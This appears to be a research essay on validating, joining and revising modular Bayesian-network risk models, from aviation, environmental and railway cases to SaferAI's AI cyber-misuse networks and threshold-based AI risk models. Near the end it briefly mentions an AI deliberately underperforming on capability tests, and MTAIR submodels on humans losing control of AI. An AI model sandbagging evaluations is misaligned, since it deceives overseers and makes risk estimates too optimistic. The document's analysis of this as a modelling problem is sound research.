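DNV calculated every fault tree twice, once from the accident down to its causes and once from the causes up, and checked that the results were identical. The contributions of each failure's causes had to add up to one, and a second person reviewed each part. The Delft team then rebuilt the trees as Bayesian networks, which provided another check on the logic. Where NLR and DNV had estimated the same event independently, the consortium compared their figures.

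The consortium also loaded 8,969 aviation accidents and incidents into a tracking program to make sure its estimates used every relevant case and counted none twice. A separate database recorded the source of each number in the model and graded its quality, from direct counts of events down to expert judgement.

Straub and Der Kiureghian tested their network for a single structure against a simulation with a million random samples. They tried one case without strength measurements and three with different measurements. The probability of failure ranged from 0.7% to 24%, and the network's answer was within the simulation's margin of error in all four cases. They report no such test for the whole railway.

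These tests show whether a module calculates what its builders intended, but not whether they included the right causes. Krugla (2008), for example, analysed the CATS module for maintenance technicians separately and tested how sensitive it was to its inputs. The final report still describes maintenance as an underdeveloped part of the model, for which the team lacked data.

### How correct modules can give a wrong whole

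The most familiar reason is an omitted shared cause, as in the earlier example of the two attack pathways. The CATS report gives the example of a cooling system whose two pumps share a power supply.

The railway model may have a similar gap. It correlates the strengths of the parts within a bridge but treats the strengths of different bridges as independent. If one contractor had used poor steel in all three bridges, the model would understate the chance of them failing together.

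Adding the missing link can introduce a new mistake. Suppose accident records give a probability of 0.001 for a certain pilot error. The team then adds a node for fatigue, which affects 20% of flights and triples the probability of the error. If the team keeps 0.001 as the probability for rested crews, the average rises to 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.0014. This is 40% too high, because the records already included tired crews.

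To restore the correct average, the team has to lower the probability for rested crews to about 0.0007. Anyone who then tests the module alone against the historical record will conclude that this number is wrong. Tests of single modules become less reliable as a team represents more shared causes. The CATS team had this problem across its whole model. It first calibrated the model with the dependencies left implicit in the data, and had to calibrate it again after making them explicit. After that, the team could no longer compare the numbers in individual sections directly with historical data.

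The CATS report warns that differences of a factor of 1.5 quickly build up to orders of magnitude. If six successive steps are each too high by that factor, the result is too high by a factor of about 11, even though a reviewer might accept each step as close enough.

A model's total accident rate can also be right while its rates for individual outcomes are wrong, because the errors cancel out. During recalibration, the CATS team adjusted the events that contributed most to the discrepancy until the total accident rate matched the record. This unavoidably left large percentage errors in some individual outcomes. The team tried to confine these errors to rare types of accident.

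Suppose two types of accident actually happen 8 times and 2 times per 100 million flights, but the model predicts 5 for each. The total of 10 is correct. A measure that halves the first type would prevent 4 accidents and one that halves the second would prevent 1, but the model predicts 2.5 for both, so a ministry using it to choose between the measures would see no difference.

### Tests after joining

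In a sensitivity analysis, modellers change the inputs and record how the outputs respond. The CATS team found no effects "that could not be explained by a closer look at reality". That is a weak test, because people can usually find an explanation for a result after seeing it. The test would be stronger if the experts wrote down what they expected before anyone ran the model.

A surprising result may still be correct, and a reviewer who rejects every counterintuitive result risks changing a model that works properly. In the model of a single structure, surviving for five years raises the estimated reliability. If the analyst also learns that the load in the fifth year was very high, the estimate ends up slightly lower than without that information, even though the structure has proved its strength. This is because the heavy load is evidence that the structure's surroundings are harsher than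 assumed, which makes heavy loads in later years more likely too.

The network in the algae project produced some unexpected results. It supported earlier suggestions that iron helps to trigger blooms, which prompted further research on iron. It also gave land runoff and individual sources such as factories about equal influence. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the two may really matter equally, or that the information behind those nodes may be too uncertain to separate them.

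The algae project also had a statistical model to compare with the network, built from 77 monthly records of whether *Lyngbya* was present. The version that fitted best, with almost half of the total weight, predicted blooms from the average minimum temperature alone. In the network, temperature is among the most influential factors, along with nutrients, bottom currents and light. But the monthly records contained no nutrient measurements, so the statistical model used rainfall as a stand-in and could not test the finding about iron.

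NASA's team made the most direct comparison with data. According to *Aviation Accident Modeling Using Bayesian Networks* (Ancel, 2014), the team narrowed 315 accidents to 54 and derived the model's structure from those. Experts reviewed the graph and supplied the conditional probabilities. The team then set the model's rates of system failures and environmental hazards to those in two datasets, and compared the model's likelihood of loss of control with the figure in the data.

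| | 54 accidents, 1987–2009 | 1,962 cases, 1988–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| System or component failures | 50% | 20.8% |
| Environmental hazards | 31.5% | 14.4% |
| Loss of control in the data | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Loss of control in the model | 15.9% | 10.1% |

The model is within three percentage points in both cases, but its errors have opposite signs. Between the first set and the second, the likelihood of losing control falls by 7% in the data and by 36% in the model. NASA used the model to calculate how much each technology would reduce risk, so the model's response to a change in inputs matters more than the absolute level of its estimates. If the model is too sensitive to system failures, it will overstate the benefit of technologies that prevent them.

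The comparison cannot settle this, because the two sets of data may differ in other ways that affect the loss of control. The team derived the model from the first set, so the model's agreement with that set is weaker evidence than agreement with new accidents would be.

### When accidents are too rare to test against

The CATS team could not validate its model with independent data because it had used all the available data to build and calibrate it. It left testing the model on specific cases and against other models for a later project.

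Holding back some of the data would have helped only a little. Suppose a model predicts one accident of a certain type per 10 million flights, and the next 30 million flights bring three such accidents. The prediction matches the observed rate exactly, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 per 10 million flights, so the model could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

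Events earlier in the chain are easier to test. The CATS figures for a system failure during take-off imply the following numbers for 10 million flights:

| Event | Expected number |
|---|---|
| System failure during take-off | 292 |
| Crew rejects the take-off and the aircraft stops on the runway | 172 |
| Crew continues the take-off | 120 |
| Aircraft runs off the end of the runway | 0.1 |

A few large airlines could check the first three numbers within several years. Only the last step, from a rejected take-off to an overrun, would still depend on sparse data and judgement. In a modular model, a team can test the modules that cover common events this way and focus its doubts on the other modules.

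Such tests need records of normal operations as well as accidents. This is the main point about data in *Advies betreffende het Causale Model van Luchtvaartveiligheid* (2008), an opinion by DEGAS, a Dutch advisory board on aviation safety. Crews make mistakes on every flight and usually catch them, and CATS needs data on how often this happens. The best sources include audits in which trained observers watch crews on ordinary flights. Airlines guard these records closely, and DEGAS thought only the ministry had the authority to negotiate access and guarantee confidentiality.

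Where data are missing, the model depends on experts, and the form of the questions can limit their answers. NASA's experts used a scale whose two lowest marks were 0.0001 for "impossible (almost)" and 0.05 for "very improbable". An expert who believed that something happened once in a thousand cases had no mark near that value, although the scale needed the most detail in this range because the model was of rare accidents.

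### How far revisions spread

The four teams describe several changes and what else had to change as a result. They did not publish logs of their edits or count the hours that revisions took, and they say little about what happened when experts left.

| Revision | Model | Consequence elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Dependencies between scenarios made explicit | CATS | A second calibration of the whole model |
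| Influence of company management added | CATS | A further calibration, unfinished when the project ended |
| Collision fault trees taken over from the agency Eurocontrol | CATS | Changes to how the trees handled common causes, which the network now covered |
| New safety technologies added | NASA | New probabilities for the nodes that each technology affects |
| One network for the year replaced by five monthly copies | Algal blooms | New links that carry the effects of rain and runoff from month to month |
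| Inspections of individual bridge parts in later years (not attempted) | Railway | A new design for the bridge module |

Changes to shared causes spread furthest, which is consistent with the formal results on interfaces. The CATS report recommends a more automatic method of recalibration because such changes are likely to continue. Even a local edit can affect several results. If new data showed that crews reject more take-offs, the number of continued take-offs would have to fall, and the frequencies of accidents following both rejected and continued take-offs would change.

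The Eurocontrol fault trees are the clearest example of one project reusing another's module. The consortium used them to avoid modelling collisions from scratch, but had to change them because Eurocontrol had represented common causes inside the trees, while CATS represented them in the surrounding network. A module that is complete by itself may therefore need parts removed before it fits into a larger model.

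The railway model's narrow interface limits the evidence it can accept. After the first year, a single capacity variable represents each bridge. This keeps the calculation manageable, but an inspector who measures one corroded beam in the fifth year cannot enter the result. Straub and Der Kiureghian acknowledge this limit and say further work is needed to remove it. Before simplifying a module to make it run, teams should ask what kinds of evidence they are likely to receive later.

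The algae model has the best record of growth. Hamilton, Alston and colleagues (2005), in *Integrating Science through Bayesian Belief Networks*, described an early network for the same problem. Johnson and Mengersen, in *A BN approach to modelling temporal behaviour of Lyngbya bloom initiation*, later found the opinions collected for the static network easy to extend to the monthly version. Its results matched the stakeholders' view of how blooms behave, but this is limited support because the model already relied on expert opinion. The researchers built additional networks for the size, duration and decay of blooms instead of enlarging the first one. By 2014 the model was part of a government water quality programme and covered more than the original bay.

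NASA's team used the loss-of-control model in a September 2013 review of its safety research and planned a version for future air traffic conditions. Ancel and Shih then modelled problems with automated flight decks in *Modeling Increased Complexity and the Reliance on Automation*. In *A conceptual Object-Oriented Bayesian Network (OOBN) for modeling aircraft carrier-based UAS safety*, Luxhoej (2015), a former member of the team, built a demonstration model for drones on aircraft carriers, with 70 causal factors in nine modules. These projects show that the researchers found the method worth repeating, but they are not evidence that modules from the first model could be reused in later ones. Shih and colleagues also state that object orientation simplifies maintenance, but they wrote this when the model was new and they had little maintenance to report.

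The history of CATS suggests that finding an owner for a network can be harder than building it. In 2008, DEGAS called CATS state of the art but warned that such models are never finished and that validation would still take much time and money. It advised the ministry to use the model for broad strategic questions. DEGAS feared that if officials applied CATS too early to detailed operational decisions, it could lose credibility as a cumbersome system that predicted the obvious.

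The transport minister announced in a January 2010 letter to parliament, *Veiligheidsbeleid Burgerluchtvaart* (Ministerie van Verkeer en Waterstaat, 2010), that NLR would maintain and extend CATS and look for international partners. The American aviation authority had promised continued support. But NASA's researchers reviewed existing models for their own project, concluded that they could not readily adapt the methods and software of CATS or two other systems, and built a new model. NLR's later work for the European safety project ASCOS still lists CATS among its abbreviations. There appears to be no published record of whether anyone finished the calibration for management influence or carried out the postponed tests.

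## AI risk models built from repeated parts

Quantitative models of AI risk are much newer than the aviation and environmental models, and nobody has yet maintained one through years of new evidence and staff changes. But their builders already reuse parts, so we can see what they repeat, what they leave unconnected and what they would have to redo if something changed.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project was an early attempt. Clarke, Cottier and colleagues published its summary report in 2022. The project maps disagreements about catastrophic risk from advanced AI as a hierarchy of submodels. Separate submodels cover the routes to high-level machine intelligence, how fast capabilities might improve, the possibility that training produces systems with goals of their own, and the effects of safety research. These feed into a submodel of how people might lose control of AI. A reader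 who disagrees about sudden progress can find the relevant submodel and see which later conclusions depend on it.

The project's software could accept probability estimates, but the 2022 report mainly maps arguments. Each submodel covers a different debate, so the hierarchy organises the material but reuses little of it. Many of the variables are also contested hypotheses that cannot yet be tested. Later projects modelled narrower questions quantitatively.

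### Nine scenarios from one template

SaferAI, a research organisation, published the most detailed of these models in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

The team began with lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which can be combined in hundreds of ways. With help from four cybersecurity experts, it chose nine scenarios, favouring attacks that have been common and that AI is likely to affect. The levels in the table come from a RAND scale that runs from amateurs (1) to the top units of leading states (5).

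| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (1) | Smaller businesses and banks | Phishing and altered invoices |
| Very small criminal group (2) | Organisations with sensitive data | Data theft with bought credentials |
| Very small criminal group (2) | Smaller businesses | Phishing for credentials to sell |
| Crime syndicate (3) | Banks, retailers and internet companies | Flooding a service with traffic |
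| Crime syndicate (3) | Smaller businesses | Ransomware |
| Crime syndicate (3) | Large companies | Ransomware |
| Leading cyber institution (4) | Regional electricity utility | Sabotage |
| Leading cyber institution (4) | Large multi-state utility | Sabotage |
| Top state unit (5) | Defence contractor | Espionage with self-altering malware |

Each scenario has its own Bayesian network, but all nine contain the same four types of factor: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Their product is the expected annual loss. In an invented example, 100 groups that each made 20 attempts a year, succeeded 5% of the time and caused $200,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $20 million a year. If AI raised every factor by 20%, the loss would slightly more than double.

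The probability of success breaks down further into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access, moving through the victim's network and removing data. For each scenario, the team kept only the tactics the attack needed to succeed. The team considered mapping every possible route through a typical company network, but data at that level are sparse, and experts would have had to supply too many probabilities.

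A single step covers every use of a tactic, which keeps the network small but makes the probabilities harder for experts to estimate. For example, an attacker may need to move from machine to machine five times, and the expert has to give one probability for all five moves.

The steps are also not fully separate. In some scenarios, the networks set the success probability of reconnaissance to 100%, because an attacker who cannot prepare never launches the attack. AI can still improve the preparation, but the estimates for other steps have to account for that improvement. New evidence about AI-assisted reconnaissance would therefore leave the reconnaissance node unchanged but require a review of the estimates for several neighbouring nodes.

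### Why the networks are underparameterised

To find the probability that a whole attack succeeds, the network multiplies along the chain of steps:

P(attack succeeds) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

Here sᵢ stands for success at step i, and B for the AI's score on a test of hacking skill. Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step succeeded. (For chains of three or more steps, this is exact if success at one step implies success at all the earlier ones.)

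Experts can easily forget that assumption when giving an estimate. In the earlier pathway example, the first step succeeds with probability 0.29 when averaged over attackers, and the second with probability 0.19. The probability that both succeed is 0.074, higher than the product of the two (0.055), because attackers who get past the first step are more skilled than average and succeed at the second with probability 0.255. SaferAI's experts have to make this adjustment in their heads, because the scenario fixes the general type of attacker and no node represents differences in skill within that type.

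Murray and colleagues call the result a "somewhat underparameterized network" because half of each conditional probability table is missing. Experts do not estimate how likely a step is to succeed if the previous one failed. That half is not needed to calculate the overall probability of success, since one failed step ends the attack.

Other questions do need the probability that the second step succeeds when the first fails. Suppose the first step succeeds with probability 0.5, and the second with probability 0.4 after the first, so the attack succeeds with probability 0.20. If a company discovers that the second step succeeded, the probability that the first did too could be anything from 0.29 to 1, depending on the missing number. A security team therefore could not use the network to reason backwards from signs of an intrusion, although such reasoning is one of the main reasons to use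 a Bayesian network.

A similar link is missing between the four factors. If companies improved their defences and attacks failed more often, some criminals would presumably give up. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not measure this relationship, so someone would have to revise the number of attackers by hand.

### From a test score to a risk estimate

The top nodes of each network hold scores on two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies paid rewards. Each factor that depends on AI is tied to one of the two benchmarks. Given the hardest task an AI can solve, experts estimate the probability that a criminal group using it completes a particular step.

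This design lets experts answer questions about AI systems that do not exist yet. When a better system is released, the team looks up its score, enters it in the benchmark node and reads off the new risk.

Real scores do not fit the scale neatly, because AI systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones. BountyBench has no official order of difficulty, so the team used a language model to rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system at the time had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, whose ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would exceed 113, so the network treats the system as able to solve every task up to 14. It had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. Also solving task 47, the hardest, would have raised its level only to 17.

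Neither benchmark tests social engineering, the manipulation of people. Yet the amateur phishing scenario showed the largest proportional increase in risk from 2025 AI. The language model that supplied the estimates gave AI's ability to write personalised emails and gather information about victims as the reason for them. The benchmark node in that scenario is therefore at best an indirect measure of the abilities phishing requires.

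### What the estimates cost

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in a study of one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses. The scenario's network has ten factors, and the experts considered five benchmark tasks for each, so each expert made 50 estimates per round. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies within that range. SaferAI therefore asked each expert for 200 numbers per round, with reasons. After a group discussion, the experts repeated all the estimates.

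In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues say that one scenario takes up to a month of part-time work. They already skip factors whose probability without AI is above 85%, because AI can add little to them. The shared template saves design work but does not reduce this estimation work, since every scenario needs its own numbers. Nine scenarios of the same size would require 450 estimates from each expert per round.

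The team then combines the answers by simulation. Each run picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks with a 10% success rate and another expects 1,000 with a 40% rate. They predict 10 and 400 successful attacks, an average of 205. Picking an expert separately for each factor would add two combinations that neither expert believes in, with 40 and 100 successes, and lower the average to about 138.

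Simulating one expert at a time keeps each person's view intact but makes the work hard to divide among experts. In SaferAI's design, every run needs a complete set of answers from one person, so an expert on malware also has to estimate ransom payments and the number of criminal groups. Smith, Leonelli and their co-authors identified conditions under which separate panels can each be responsible for their own module.

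For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, instead of experts. They gave it five different professional backgrounds and asked for estimates from each. On the one scenario that experts had also assessed, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

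Because the factors multiply, estimates can agree well on probabilities and still disagree on risk. If the language model's estimates of all three quantities were 70% below the experts', their product would be under 3% of the experts' figure. The actual gap was smaller, but in some cases the experts' estimates of the increase in risk were still more than ten times the model's. Nobody has measured these quantities directly, so it is unclear whether the experts or the model came closer to the truth.

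The substitute estimates also have some odd features, as the language model sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks. In the scenarios on espionage and on ransomware against large companies, the networks' risk estimates are lower with 2025 AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model predicting that current tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to it giving narrower ranges than the baseline data, which lowers the average when the baseline is very skewed. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

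Human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor's value with AI at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

The team ran one good test of its review process. Before sending a baseline model to a reviewer, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging evidence that an expert can catch bad numbers inside a single module, but the test involved only one reviewer, and reviewing modules one by one does not replace testing them together.

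### No network joins the nine

The nine networks share a layout and a vocabulary, but they are not instances of one class. "Initial access" appears in several of them with different probabilities, which may be reasonable because breaking into a small firm is unlike breaking into an electricity utility. However, correcting "initial access" in one network does not update the others, even if the same correction applies to them.

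Murray and colleagues raise the possibility of chaining networks together as future work. Their example is the scenario in which a small group steals credentials and sells them. Most of the damage comes later, when a buyer uses the credentials in an attack, and the current network estimates that damage only roughly. Feeding the credential-theft network's output into the ransomware network would improve the estimate. However, the ransomware network begins with criminals exploiting a flaw in a public website, which someone who has bought a password does not need to do. The team would first have to add a second starting point for attackers who already have credentials.

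The paired scenarios are meant to show whether AI helps attackers move from small victims to large ones. A syndicate that makes this move should be subtracted from the number of attackers in one network and added to the number in the other, but each network has its own estimate and nothing keeps the two consistent.

All the networks use the same two benchmarks, so a team could join them at those nodes fairly easily. The joined network would still omit the shared cause that most worries Murray and colleagues, which is that tests may underestimate what an AI can do, either because the testers did not try hard enough or because the AI deliberately underperformed. Every scenario would then be too optimistic at once. They expect the probability of such underestimation to matter more than any other parameter once a model includes it.

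If each network allowed for this separately, the expected total loss would be right, but the estimated chance of every scenario being worse than expected in the same year would be far too low, as with the ten attack pathways earlier. Decision-makers who care about the worst year therefore need the joined version.

### One network around a threshold

In January 2026 Jackson and colleagues proposed starting from the decision a risk model is meant to inform. AI developers have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards or hold back a system. Many of these thresholds rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" and treat danger as either present or absent. The same elements recur across companies, including the attacker's skill, the discovery of unknown software flaws and the automation of entire attacks.

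Jackson and colleagues' method splits a threshold into elements, such as automation, and each element into measurable variables. These variables become nodes in a causal network that ends in a node with states such as "low" and "intolerable". An element like automation could be linked to several threat scenarios, so it is a natural candidate for a reusable module, although Jackson and colleagues do not define interfaces for it.

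A small phishing network illustrates the approach. It includes the AI's command of language and the company's email filters, and its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious message. Including both factors matters because filters could block many persuasive messages. In one cited experiment, automated, personalised phishing persuaded 54% of recipients to click, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same research found that a language model could detect 97.25% of phishing messages. If every personalised message had to pass such a filter, only about 1.5% would reach a recipient and get a click. This calculation assumes that well-written messages are as easy to detect as clumsy ones, which is doubtful, so the network needs arrows from writing quality to both the filter and the employee.

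| | SaferAI cyber study | Threshold network |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An attack scenario | A decision threshold |
| Repeated part | Four factor types and ATT&CK tactics | Elements that recur across thresholds |
| Main output | Expected annual loss | Probability of crossing the threshold |
| Defenders' responses | Left for later work | Nodes in the network |
| Reasoning from effects to causes | Not possible | Intended |
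| State of completion | Nine networks with estimates | An illustrative example |

The last row limits what the comparison can prove. SaferAI had to make its simplifications to obtain numbers. Jackson and colleagues have not yet had to produce numbers, and they acknowledge that there is no standard way to turn test results into probabilities. A full version of their network would require the same small pool of experts to fill in the missing halves of SaferAI's tables and estimate how defenders behave.

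They also leave open whether to build one large network for many thresholds or a separate one for each class of threshold. In the near term, they expect small and medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions.

### Shared parts and rival models

Members of both projects helped write the 2026 workshop paper, in which Jackson and colleagues say that groups could share parts of graphs, lists of attackers' steps, and recurring risk factors. Sharing would reduce duplicated effort and make results easier to compare. It would also require groups to agree on definitions and decide who maintains the shared parts.

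In cybersecurity, ATT&CK provides much of the vocabulary. The workshop paper finds no equivalent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation or for loss of control. Without common names, two teams cannot easily tell whether they are modelling the same step, so a network that combines their models may count an event twice. ATT&CK was compiled from real attacks, but there is no such record for loss of control. Any catalogue of its steps would have to come from hypothetical scenarios, and experts could reasonably disagree about which steps to include.

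The framework for assessing AI risk by Wisakanto and colleagues is a partial substitute. It sorts hazards by a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the tools and access it has, and the areas of life it could affect. These categories apply to every kind of risk and help a team look for hazards systematically, but they do not provide a sequence of steps to which the team could assign probabilities.

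Even a good catalogue of steps would not show how the steps depend on each other. SaferAI's benchmark nodes capture some of the correlation between an AI's skills, because a higher score can raise the estimates for several steps at once, but not links between skills that neither benchmark measures.

Sharing is also complicated by the risk that a detailed pathway to a biological weapon could help someone follow it. Workshop participants favoured sharing general findings widely while limiting the details to trusted bodies. Encapsulation seems well suited to this, because a laboratory could release a module's output probabilities and keep its contents private. But this would hide the module's structure, and participants also suggested that a model's structure may often be more useful to others than its raw numbers. Independent evaluators would still need access to the module's contents.

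Workshop participants nearly agreed that the field should expect to use several models instead of a single unified one. The two main arguments are that different decisions call for different models, and that when the correct structure is unknown, comparing models with different assumptions shows which assumptions matter. For example, judging whether a system has crossed a threshold may require cautious upper estimates, while choosing between two safeguards only requires ranking them correctly. Two models could disagree widely about annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first, and a government could act on that ranking.

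These are good reasons to build rival models of the same risk, but weaker reasons to leave different parts of the risk unconnected, as SaferAI's nine networks are. Each network models a different scenario, so one network's results cannot be used to check another's. Adding up the results would not give the total risk from cyberattacks either, because the nine scenarios cover only part of it. Workshop participants noted that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound.

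Some questions can be answered only by joining the scenarios, such as how likely several disasters are in one year or which safeguard helps most across all of them. The main objections are that each connection requires more estimates from people who are already hard to recruit, and that a wrong connection can spread one team's mistake into everyone else's results, whereas a faulty stand-alone model misleads only its own users.

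Reusing parts across rival models also makes it less useful to compare or average them, because the models share any errors in those parts. If three models have independent errors of equal size, averaging them reduces the typical error by 42%. If half of the variance in each model's error comes from a component that all three share, averaging reduces it by only 18%, and the models agree more closely than their accuracy warrants. Shared sources of estimates cause the same problem. One language model supplied the numbers for eight of SaferAI's scenarios, so a bias in it would affect all eight, and comparing them with each other would not expose it. Another concern, raised in the workshop paper, is that the estimator belongs to the class of systems whose risk it is estimating.

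### When a benchmark reaches its ceiling

SaferAI's simulations depend on benchmark scores from October 2025, when the best system in the study solved 55% of Cybench, up from about 20% earlier that year. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a score of roughly 100% with 30 attempts per task. This is not strictly comparable with the 55%, because SaferAI's benchmark node is meant to reflect success at the first attempt, but several stronger models have followed and Cybench no longer distinguishes the best systems well. BountyBench, on which the top score in the study was 12.5%, appears less often in developers' reports, and its current status is less clear.

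While benchmark scores are still rising within the scale, the team can update the model as intended, by changing the setting of a benchmark node and rerunning the simulation without consulting the experts again. This is the strongest point in SaferAI's favour on revision. It assumes that the experts' answers from 2025 still hold, but those answers took defences largely as they were then, and companies may have improved them since.

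Once scores reach the benchmark's maximum, the node has no higher state, so the network would give the same estimate for every later system, however capable. Murray and colleagues require benchmarks on which the best systems still score well below the maximum, so by their rules Cybench now needs a replacement. Replacing it changes the states of a variable that many probability tables depend on, and in any modular network this kind of revision requires the most changes elsewhere.

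| Change | What the team has to redo | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| A new AI system scores higher, but below the ceiling | The setting of a benchmark node | All expert estimates |
| A harder benchmark replaces Cybench | Every estimate tied to Cybench, in every scenario | Attack steps, baselines, estimates tied to BountyBench |
| One expert withdraws | The simulation | The other experts' estimates |
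| A new expert joins | A full set of estimates from that person | Everyone else's estimates |
| An attack gains an extra step | Estimates for that step and the one after it | Most other estimates |
| Safeguards start to keep criminals away from the best AI | A new factor for access, probably shared by all scenarios | Estimates that assume full access |

The changes are harder to handle when they occur together. Suppose that five of the ten factors in the ransomware network depend on Cybench. Replacing it would require 25 new estimates per expert in each round if the original nine experts are willing to return. If they are not, new experts would have to supply all 50 estimates, because each run of the simulation needs a full set from one person. Otherwise, the team would have to mix answers from different people and lose the consistency that it designed the simulation to protect.

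Redoing the estimates takes little effort for the scenarios that rely on a language model. But the team would probably use a newer model, whose answers might differ from the old one's for reasons unrelated to the benchmark. To separate the two effects, the team could first ask the new model the old questions.

SaferAI draws arrows from the benchmark score to the attack steps. Under the measurement idiom, both would instead depend on a separate node for the AI's actual capability. The experts' estimates would be tied to levels of capability, so replacing a benchmark would affect only the table that links capability to the new score. With five capability levels and five possible scores, that table needs 20 probabilities, and all nine scenarios could share it.

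This version would also handle a perfect score more sensibly. Suppose that capability is medium, high or extreme, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that the chance of a perfect score is 0.1, 0.9 and 1 respectively. After a perfect score, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.52 and 0.38. The result makes medium capability unlikely but does little to distinguish high from extreme, so the risk estimate still reflects uncertainty between those two levels, as it should. Modellers could then attach a second, harder benchmark to the same node. In the present design, tying one factor to two benchmarks with five levels each would require experts to consider up to 25 combinations instead of five.

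The drawback of a hidden capability node is that experts would have to agree on what "extreme" capability means without pointing to a test, whereas anyone can check whether an AI solves a named task. A single node may also be too crude, since an AI could be far better at finding software flaws than at deceiving people. Murray and colleagues mention hidden factors of this kind as a possible extension but have not built them.

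Whichever way the arrows run, someone has to notice when a number is out of date. Participants in the 2026 workshop wanted each parameter to have a record of its assumptions, the evidence for them and the modellers' confidence in them. Modellers could then use threat reports, incident databases and logs of how people use AI systems to find assumptions that no longer hold. For the ransomware network, such a record would list every estimate that depends on Cybench, so the team could start recruiting experts for the replacement while the scores were still rising.
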